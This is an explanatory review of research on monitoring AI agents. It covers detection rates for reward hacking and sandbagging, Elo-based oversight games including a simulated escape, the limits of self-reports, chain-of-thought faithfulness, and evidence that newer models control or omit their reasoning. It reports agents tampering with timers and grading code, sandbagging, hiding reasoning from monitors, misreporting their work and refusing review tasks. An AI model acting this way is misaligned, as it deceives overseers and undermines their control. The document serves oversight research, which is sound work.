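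The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they acknowledged ranged from 26% to 90%. In a separate test, changing only how the computer rounded its arithmetic moved that share between 19% and 85%. A developer who measured only correct answers would not have detected this variation.

Feng and colleagues found that other behaviour varied in the same way when training did not determine when it should occur. The frequency of the phrase "Thanks for the question" ranged from 0% to 90%. When models were trained to use the phrase only after a particular marker, 19 of the 20 still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This suggests that rewarding honesty directly, as confession training does, could make reporting more consistent, but they did not test confessions, and most of their experiments used models far smaller than GPT-5.

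Confession training, which rewards honesty, changes the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory reduce the model's performance. Its alternative is to train a small set of additional weights for honest reporting and switch them off during the model's main task, so that the training cannot affect how the model does that task.

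Barak and colleagues have also not yet tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate because it has access to its own activations. They propose comparing a model's reports on its own work with its reports on another model's transcripts. If the two were equally accurate, a separate model could write the confession just as well.

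## How much AI monitors catch, and whether a weaker one can watch a stronger

How well one model detects another's faults depends on the kind of fault. METR (2025) tested AI monitors on long records of agents' work. The best monitor caught 87% of runs in which an agent cheated and 78% of runs in which it deliberately underperformed, while wrongly flagging 5% of correct runs. METR ran the test because it had begun using language models to monitor its own evaluations and had no labelled examples to check the monitors against.

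### The MALT transcripts

METR's MALT collection contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks. It mainly covers two faults, reward hacking and sandbagging, and METR obtained its examples of each differently.

The 103 examples of reward hacking occurred naturally. METR looked for suspiciously high scores, searched the transcripts for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had a person review every candidate. In one run, METR asked an agent to speed up a program that trains a model. The agent skipped the training and submitted the original model as the result.

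METR found almost no natural sandbagging, so it produced 1,505 examples by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. The model sabotaged the task in 445 of them and refused it in 419. In the rest, it solved only part of the problem, imitated a weaker model, or reasoned about whether this was the kind of task it should do badly on. Its written reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have made detection too easy, so a second model edited the reasoning to change "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

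Each monitor read a transcript in pieces and rated it from 0 to 10. The comparison set was 1,014 runs that people had checked and found harmless. METR chose a false-alarm rate of 5% because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

GPT-5 was the best monitor. Hiding the agents' written reasoning from the monitors had little effect on how well they detected reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code, but it made them worse at detecting sandbagging.

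These rates are uncertain. With only 103 examples of reward hacking, chance alone could move the 87% by six or seven points in either direction. METR gave every monitor the same simple prompt, and better prompts might raise the rates. But the prompted sabotage was often obvious, and a capable agent might hide it better.

The monitors missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock that the scoring program used, so that its code appeared to take a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

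### The same test with newer models

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test a year later. It reused GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and kept METR's prompt almost unchanged. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

All the monitors flagged one run in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to build a system for solving programming contest problems. The agent found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the library so that every answer would pass. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have got them to do it, but a company that switched to one of these models without checking could lose its monitoring.

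Detection of reward hacking rose from 87% to nearly 100%, but detection of sandbagging barely changed from METR's 78%, possibly because some of the sandbagging transcripts contain too little evidence for any reader, including a more capable monitor, to recognise the fault.

### Estimating how common a fault is

Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors do not seem suitable where catching nearly every fault is very important, because catching more faults also produces more false alarms. They consider the monitors extremely useful for estimating how common a fault is.

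An estimate of this kind doesn't require anyone to know which alarms are real. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate, a the false-alarm rate and q the share of runs that the monitor flags, then

q = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)a, so b = (q − a) / (1 − m − a).

Suppose a monitor with a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 800 of 10,000 runs, or 8%. The formula gives b = 0.03/0.75, or 4%, so about 400 runs are faulty. The monitor has flagged about 320 of these and missed about 80, and its other 480 or so alarms are false. A company could use estimates like this to compare two versions of an agent without investigating any alarms.

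The method is much less reliable for rare faults. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.1% and the company believed it was 5%, a set of runs with no faults would appear to have a fault rate of about 0.13%. If only one run in 1,000 is faulty, that error is larger than the true fault rate. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore applies best to faults that occur in at least a few per cent of runs. The error rates must also be the same in real use as in the test, which is doubtful when the faults in the test came from instructions to misbehave.

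### AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 models as monitors on a wider range of faults, mostly in much shorter pieces of work. Their 3,010 samples come in pairs, one faulty and one harmless, drawn from question answering, programming and reasoning tasks:

| Category | Samples | Typical fault | How the monitors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Writing insecure code or helping with a harmful request | Fewest misses |
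| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | Changing a correct answer because of a misleading cue | Many misses, few false alarms |
| Specification gaming | 876 | Exploiting a loophole in how the task is assessed | Moderate error rates that varied greatly between models |

For the sycophancy samples, Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the suggested wrong answer with it. This separates the cue's influence from ordinary mistakes. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree that the model had exploited a loophole.

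Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. False-alarm rates varied about as widely, and models that missed fewer faults tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation was only moderate (−0.54), so some models did better than others on both. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast were among the most balanced, while many open models had either a high miss rate or a high false-alarm rate.

Asking a monitor to quote evidence for its verdict made it miss fewer safety violations but raise far more false alarms. It did little to help the monitor detect sycophancy, probably because a cue's influence can spread through an answer without appearing in any one sentence.

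Yang and colleagues also tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by training it on known faults. Training on insecure code reduced its miss rate for that fault from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in code to 86%. Even after training on 153,581 samples from all the categories, the model missed 70% of unfamiliar specification gaming, compared with 49% before training.

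A company that trains its monitor on last year's incidents could therefore make it worse at detecting a new kind of fault, and a test of old incidents would show only the improvement. The result comes mainly from one small model, though Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a version twice as large.

### Faults outside the tests

In both tests, a monitor judges one piece of work at a time, which excludes faults that develop slowly. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how such a fault could arise, according to researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. As agents write more of a company's code and tests, other agents and human reviewers use that work as their standard for what is normal. If the agents consistently overlook one kind of error, the tests meant to catch it will gradually miss it too, without any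 single transcript containing a clear fault.

The tests also exclude faults spread across several agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents coordinated through a message board, and one agent might have contributed only a harmless-looking message. A monitor that read only that agent's transcript could judge that transcript correctly and still miss the attack.

Unlabelled faults are harder to account for, because a miss rate calculated from labelled examples leaves them out. METR found its reward hacking largely through unusual scores and telltale words, so a cheat with an ordinary score and bland language would probably not be among the 103 examples. METR estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless, or roughly 490, are mislabelled.

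A model trained to hide its sandbagging may leave nothing in its transcripts for a monitor to flag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. According to the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers took part, neither automated tools nor people could identify them from transcripts, because the first team had trained the models to imitate weaker ones very closely. Methods that examined the models' internals were more promising.

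METR expects the same difficulty with real sandbagging and suggests comparing a model's results across many tasks. The 78% detection rate therefore applies only to sandbagging that leaves signs in a transcript, and the rate could be far lower for a model that has learned to leave none.

### The cost of monitoring and human review

The computing cost of routine monitoring has fallen. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in model outputs once added 23% to the computing cost of running a model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by checking in two stages, as its classifier for coding agents does.

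Investigating a serious incident is still expensive. Hall and Thompson note that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to examine the Hugging Face attack. The attack left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for analysing the message board. OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

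Human attention is harder to expand than computing power. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's staff read about thirty summaries a week from the company's internal monitoring, after automated layers have filtered out the rest. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses language models to search for cheating in its evaluations because people could not feasibly read every transcript.

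A small amount of human review can still make a large difference. In an Anthropic experiment with three saboteur models, an automated auditor working alone identified only one. A person who read some of the transcripts that the auditor scored highest for concerning behaviour found the evidence needed to catch the other two. The scores helped the person choose what to read, even where the auditor's conclusions were wrong.

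Srikumar and Nguyen recommend focusing monitoring on agents that could do the most damage, such as one that checks loan applications, and spending less on one that summarises meetings. They also want companies to record less detail, since keeping every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a bank with thousands of new clients a day. Recording less saves money but risks discarding a record needed to explain a fault.

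### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Cost usually pushes companies towards monitors less capable than the agents they watch. For the most capable model in the world, no more capable monitor exists. People face the same problem, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of someone trying to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

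The MALT results provide little evidence about whether a weaker monitor can watch a stronger agent, because the best monitors were more capable than many of the agents they watched. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are much newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced all the prompted sandbagging.

An old argument from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, seems to rule out a simple monitor for a complex machine. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By variety he meant the number of different states something can be in. Suppose a system faces D different disturbances, and a regulator has R possible responses. If the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes, then

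number of outcomes ≥ D / R.

Ashby summarised his law of requisite variety as "only variety can destroy variety". A regulator with 3 responses to 12 disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 4. It would need 12 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

The law is less of an obstacle to monitors than it appears, because blocking breaks its main assumption. Blocking has the same result whatever the command was, since the command does not run. A monitor that can only allow or block can therefore deal with any number of dangerous commands, provided it can tell them apart from safe ones.

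Ashby also showed that the information a regulator receives limits how well it can perform, and this limit does apply to monitors. If a faulty run and a correct run look identical in the evidence a monitor receives, it cannot tell them apart, however capable it is. Giving a weak monitor more evidence may therefore help more than replacing it with a stronger one.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ashby (1970) made a stronger-sounding claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If a monitor had to contain a full model of the agent it watched, a much weaker monitor could not do the job.

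In their set-up, the system is in some state s, the regulator takes an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. A good regulator makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises their entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum always takes the same action in the same state, so that r = h(s) for some function h. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Switching entirely to whichever outcome was already more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions produce that outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

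The usual criticism is that the function h is a "model" only in a very weak sense, because it can ignore almost everything about the system. If the best action is the same in every state, a regulator that always takes that action counts as a model of the system, even though the regulator contains no information about the system. The theorem does not require the regulator to contain a simulation that could predict what the system will do next.

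The theorem also assumes that the regulator can observe the state s, which is often the hardest part of monitoring. Predictable outcomes can still be bad. If an agent deleted the database every time, the entropy of the outcomes would be zero.

Neither of Ashby's results rules out a weaker machine watching a stronger one. A monitor needs enough evidence and skill to tell faulty from correct behaviour. That may be much less than it would need to do the agent's work, since checking is often easier than doing. How much skill it needs has to be found by experiment.

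### Skill ratings for monitors and the systems they watch

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how a monitor's chance of success changes as the watched system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to hide something or escape and the other tries to stop it.

They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A monitor with rating G beats a watched system with rating W with a probability of

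p = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A monitor that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one for monitoring and one for evading a monitor. They then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected performance in a game to be flat below some minimum level of general skill, then rise in a straight line, and level off once models played perfectly. Results in a simple counting game followed this pattern.

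In the four main games, more general skill did not help both sides equally. The last column gives the monitor's estimated chance of success when the watched system is 400 points ahead in general skill:

| Game | What the watched side tries to do | Which side gains more from general skill | Monitor's estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One hidden player avoids exposure by five others | Monitor | 13.5% |
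| Debate | Two debaters with opposing answers each try to persuade a judge | Monitor | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A programmer hides a flaw in code that still passes its tests | Watched system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI in a simulated company tries to escape | Monitor | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games a random player would almost never win, so success rates of around 10% reflect some skill, but they would still be far too low for a monitor that had to prevent a serious fault.

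The detailed results for Backdoor Code are more encouraging than the 10% figure alone. Even the strongest attackers did not succeed significantly more than half the time against the weakest monitors. Stronger attackers did better mainly because their backdoors were more likely to work, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The 10% figure comes from fitting straight lines to the results, which assumes that neither side's performance levels off.

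The experiment has other weaknesses. The models deceived because a prompt told them to, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. People's votes on chatbot answers measure popularity as well as ability. Engels and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o, which are well behind those of 2026, so the slopes they found may not apply to current agents.

### What a chain of monitors adds

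A developer might divide one large gap in capability into several small ones. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then become the trusted monitor of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

In the simplest case, each extra point of general skill adds one point to both sides' ratings in the game. Let Δ be the total gap in general skill, n the number of steps, and A the monitor's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general skill. The chance of success is then

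p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))]ⁿ.

For a total gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Monitor's advantage at equal skill | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 85% |
| 200 points | 3% | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| −200 points | 0.3% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A chain helps a lot when the game strongly favours the monitor, helps only slightly when the advantage is small, and does harm when the game favours the watched system. Too many steps also reduce the chance of success, because each one can fail.

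The success rates for the four games are already based on the best number of steps, so adding more monitors would not raise them. For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number grows with the gap. For Backdoor Code, it is two at moderate gaps and one at large gaps, where the attacker has gained the advantage.

The formula also treats the steps as independent, although models in a chain might share blind spots. And it assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its monitor has succeeded, but making a model trustworthy is much harder than winning one game against it. Engels and colleagues call more realistic tests the most important future work.

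### Weaker supervisors and a sandbagging model

A weaker supervisor may be able to correct a stronger model without detecting its faults one by one. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports on a study from the MATS programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when its instructions called for it. A second team tried to restore the model's performance through further training supervised only by weaker models. The first team knew the second team's methods in full and could prepare for them.

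When the model was rewarded for answers that a weaker supervisor approved, training nearly always failed. The model learned to write convincing wrong answers, which raised its reward without improving its accuracy. This is direct evidence that a more capable model can fool a weaker judge, at least when it gets many attempts and is rewarded for each success.

Training the model first to imitate the weaker supervisor's answers worked much better. It interrupted the model's sandbagging, so the model began to attempt correct answers, which later rewards could reinforce. Imitation and rewards together recovered 88% to 99% of the model's full performance in mathematics, science and programming, even when the supervisor was the small Llama 3.1-8B.

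Based on this result, a capability gap seems less serious for training than the Elo estimates suggest it is for monitoring. But The Decoder describes a model that researchers had taught to sandbag on command, and a habit acquired during a model's original training might be harder to remove. A developer also can't use the method to find out whether a particular model is sandbagging.

### A test that could settle the question

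A decisive experiment would keep one monitor fixed while making the system it watches steadily more capable. Researchers would train a series of models to commit known faults and hide them, give those models full information about the monitor, and set the monitor's false-alarm rate at a level a company could tolerate, such as 0.1%. People who had no part in developing the monitor would choose the faults, so that some would be new to it.

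If the monitor's miss rate stayed level as the capability gap grew, a weaker machine could watch a stronger one, at least across the range tested. If the miss rate rose steadily even when the monitor could use activations and network records as well as transcripts, better evidence would not be enough to make up for the monitor's lower capability. The answer may depend on the fault, since deleting a table leaves a record that a weak monitor can check, while subtly bad research may require a judge nearly as capable as its author.

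The experiment would need many more faults than most existing tests contain. A monitor would have to catch about 300 independent faults without missing any to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, and researchers would need a new set of that size for each level of capability. A company could also run its current monitor on each new generation of models before release, to find out whether the miss rate is rising in time to replace the monitor.

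## Whether a machine's own account of its behaviour can be trusted

A weak monitor's task would be much easier if the agent it watched gave an honest and accurate account of its own work, because the monitor could check that account instead of working out what the agent had done and why. How reliable such an account is depends on what information a machine can access about itself and whether it reports that information.

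### Popper's limit on self-description

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine can never complete a description of its own present state. Writing the description takes time and changes the machine's memory, so the description is out of date before it is finished. The machine can describe its past completely, but it cannot fully predict its own future, because the prediction would have to start from a complete description of the present.

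A second machine, D, can describe a machine, C, more fully than C can describe itself, because D's calculations happen outside C and do not alter it. D needs enough memory to hold C's whole state, and it must run faster than C to predict what C will do. C must not receive the prediction, because it could then do the opposite, just as an adversarial model with a copy of its judge can do the opposite of what the copy predicts. D has the same difficulty as C in describing itself.

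Memory imposes a similar limit. Suppose C has 10 bits of memory and sets aside 4 of them for a description of all 10. C has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states but only 2⁴ = 16 possible descriptions, so on average 64 states share each description.

Popper's argument doesn't rule out partial self-reports, which are usually all a monitor needs. A machine can easily record whether it deleted a table, for example, because the answer takes only one bit. A program can even print its own complete code, because the code stays the same while the program runs.

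A machine's account of its own behaviour has to be selective, and a language model's account must leave out almost everything the model computes. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations in each layer computes about 655,000 numbers for every token. If its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, each token it writes can carry at most 17 bits of information. Only experiments can show whether the account includes the parts a monitor needs.

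### Planting a concept in a model's activations

Asking a model what it is thinking proves little, because a model trained on human writing about thought can give a plausible answer without observing anything in itself. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem by changing a model's activations, so he knew what a correct answer would be.

1. He recorded the activations for text that contained a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted the activations for similar text without it. The difference is a vector v that represents the concept.
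2. He told the model that he might plant a thought in it, and asked whether it noticed one and what the thought was about.
3. While the model answered, he added a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer, replacing h with h + αv.

The model had to report the planted concept before writing anything related to it, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words, as any reader could.

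Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, noticed and named the planted concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most favourable layer and strength. When Lindsey planted nothing, it almost never reported a planted concept. A model could not name the right concept this often by guessing, so some of its reports must have depended on its activations.

But a monitor that relied on this ability would miss about 80% of planted concepts, even when the signal was strong and the question came at the right moment. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) cites Lindsey's work as evidence that models' reports of their internal states are still unreliable. A planted concept is also an unusual event inside a model, so the test doesn't establish that a model would notice an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a request, which may leave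 nothing unusual in its activations.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

The case for self-monitoring depends on a model having some access to itself that an outsider lacks, which philosophers call privileged self-knowledge. A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour may still lack this access, because another model with similar training might make the same prediction.

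In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested whether language models have privileged access to their own knowledge of language. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and researchers can read that probability directly. They can also ask the model which of two sentences is more acceptable. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage in the open models they tested, although the models often answered correctly.

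In contrast, an earlier experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

The two results are compatible if models can learn to predict some of their own behaviour but do not use that ability when they judge sentences. Neither experiment included questions about a model's own misconduct. Barak and colleagues' proposal for confessions would test that directly by comparing a model's reports on its own work with its reports on another model's transcripts.

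### Translating activations into text

A second machine can also read the activations and write the account. In 2026 Anthropic developed a system for this called a natural language autoencoder, which has two parts. The first turns an activation into a written explanation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone:

h → explanation → ĥ.

Training reduces the difference between h and its reconstruction, ĥ. An explanation that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so the first part learns to include it. People do not have to supply correct explanations, which they could not write.

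Both parts start as copies of the model under study, but training rewards them only for accurate reconstruction. The explanations are therefore closer to Popper's second machine than to a self-report, since the model under study does not select what they include.

Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6, to check whether the model suspected it was being tested. The explanations showed signs of suspicion in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never stated a suspicion. The method also found such signs about 4% of the time in ordinary use, where there was no test to detect, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

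The explanations also contain made-up details. Anthropic found that recurring themes are more trustworthy than specific claims, and that the results depend on which layer the activations come from. Writing hundreds of tokens to explain one activation takes too much computation to do for every token. The method is better suited to giving investigators leads than to raising alarms by itself.

Another Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, identifies words that a model's activations make it more likely to say later. When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens found "spider", which never appeared in the text. Researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6, showing that the model had used "spider" to calculate its answer.

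The concepts the lens can read account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass these concepts altogether, as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. A habitual fault could therefore be missing from both the model's written account and this kind of translation.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

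Most monitors that use an agent's own account of its behaviour read its written reasoning. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the factors that led to the answer. They can test this by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when a note in the question suggests C. The note probably caused the change, so a complete account would mention it.

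Anthropic ran this test on two models in April 2025. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

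Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint that the answer is C might lead a model to look for reasons to choose C and write down those it finds. Those reasons would have helped it reach the answer, but its account would omit why it looked for them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

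The objection weakens the claim that 75% of Claude's accounts were false, since many may only have been incomplete. But an incomplete account can still cause a monitor to miss a fault. Suppose an agent reads a web page with planted instructions and then writes a sensible plan for sending a file to an outside address. The plan may accurately predict the agent's next action, which gives the monitor enough information to block the transfer. But if the plan doesn't mention the web page, the monitor may assume the transfer is part of the user's request.

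Invented justifications are a more serious problem than omissions because they can answer a monitor's questions before it asks them.

### When the reasoning makes a monitor worse

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a case in which a monitor missed more faults when it was shown more of an agent's own account. The result appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model. In a security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored logs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the agent's full reasoning.

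OpenAI did not state how many logs AISI compared, and the precision of the result depends heavily on that number. A 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from roughly 20 to 44 percentage points with 100 separate logs in each condition, but from about 4 to 60 with only 20. The effect would probably be real in both cases, but with 20 logs it could be small.

OpenAI also did not explain why the monitor got worse. The agent may have given a plausible explanation that led the monitor to classify the violation as legitimate. The extra text may instead have made the monitor more likely to overlook the violation, or less likely to flag anything. The miss rate alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a monitor that had become more lenient in general would also have raised fewer false alarms, which the miss rate does not count.

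AISI could not fully test whether it mattered who developed the monitor, because OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Other studies found that seeing the reasoning helps monitors. Exame describes tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in which monitors that saw the reasoning found problems they missed when they saw only the actions. In METR's tests on the MALT transcripts, hiding the reasoning made monitors worse at detecting sandbagging.

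The difference may lie in how much the actions reveal. An attack on a system outside the agent's permitted area is visible in the log, so the agent's reasoning adds little except a possible excuse. Deliberate underperformance can look exactly like an honest failure, and the reasoning may contain the only sign of intent. A misleading account also does the most damage in such cases. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

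A company could reduce the risk by having one monitor read only the actions and another read the reasoning as well, and investigating whenever either raised an alarm. In AISI's simulation, this arrangement would have missed at most 19% of the violations if the first monitor performed as it did alone. It would also produce more false alarms than either monitor alone. Anthropic's decision to withhold an agent's explanations from its classifier follows the same logic for actions that the classifier can judge without them.

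### Reasoning that the model needs to write

Written reasoning is better evidence when the model could not have done the task without it. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, so most have to write out the steps, which leaves a record others can read. A language model also uses its text as working memory. If a fault needs a long calculation or an elaborate plan, some of that work should appear in the text.

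To test whether GPT-6 Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, OpenAI gave it secret mathematical problems to solve alongside its main task. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor set to look for irrelevant mathematics always detected the work. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not hide such reasoning.

Many harmful acts need much less thought than a mathematical problem. Deleting a database table takes one command, and an agent can decide to do it without writing down any reasoning. Even a complicated plan may need only notes that look innocent. An agent that intended to copy customer data overnight could write down the backup schedule and the file sizes without stating its purpose.

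Written reasoning gives less protection as models become able to do more without it. AISI estimated that Astra, without any written reasoning, could solve half of the mathematical problems that take a person about 30 minutes. The nearest competing model had the same success rate on problems that take a person about an eighth as long. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the estimate too high.

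### The decline OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It depends on the system's actions and other evidence as well as its written reasoning. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" from previous models in the part that depends on reasoning (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions also did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output.

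One cause for concern is that Astra can control what it writes. OpenAI gave the model more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter its reasoning in some way. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Share of cases in which it altered its reasoning as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
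| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures measure what a model can do when asked, and a model that can leave a word out of its reasoning on request may never choose to leave out a plan. But OpenAI also found that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it. At the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks consisted entirely of tool calls, with no written reasoning. Explicit instructions to evade the monitor reduced monitorability further.

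Astra had better results than its predecessor in other areas. OpenAI reports that it responds more safely to difficult requests, both from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as its predecessor.

Fewer flags could mean that there are fewer faults or that the monitor detects a smaller share of them. Monitors that read only actions still worked well on Astra, so lower detection is less likely to explain the whole drop in flags. This evidence applies mainly to faults that leave a trace in the actions.

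In some tests, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning, according to the OpenAI document quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The document also states that both new models were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. For instance, an agent might report that it had moved a database to a new server but not mention a table it could not open. Users depend more on these reports than on the reasoning, which few of them read.

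### The properties that make models monitorable

In May 2026 Jordan Taylor of AISI, writing in a personal capacity, judged that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, either by monitoring their reasoning or because the systems admitted it. He warned that this might be much easier in 2026 than later.

AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on while testing new models before release. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that one recent alignment failure happened during the institute's own testing.

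The results for Astra show that two of the properties are weakening, namely a model's need to write its reasoning down and its inability to control what it writes. OpenAI investigated the causes of both in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which found that models reason better without writing when their initial training leaves them with lower perplexity, meaning that they are less uncertain about the next token. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

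Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. One cause is better prediction, which a developer cannot avoid simply by leaving the reasoning alone, because it is one of the main aims of training. Training that puts direct pressure on the reasoning can reduce monitorability further.

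A third property is that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. In a November study of six models, OpenAI counted how often the models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Exame reports that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding work. These written suspicions make a test of honest reporting harder to interpret, even though they do not prove that a model changed its behaviour, because a model that recognises the test might report more honestly there than in real use.

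### Models that choose who monitors them

Self-reports are most useful when a model volunteers them in time for someone to act. In October 2026, Golchin and Wetter tested whether models would do this. They gave four models tools to open and close a channel to a monitor. To open a channel, a model had to name its misbehaviour, rate its severity, quote the evidence and explain why it had chosen that monitor.

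The tasks provoked three kinds of fault, with 50 cases of each. In two of them, a suggestion or a leaked answer could sway the response to a mathematics or science question. In the third, a personal detail such as the user's age could bias a recommendation. GPT-5 then read each complete session and decided whether there was anything to report.

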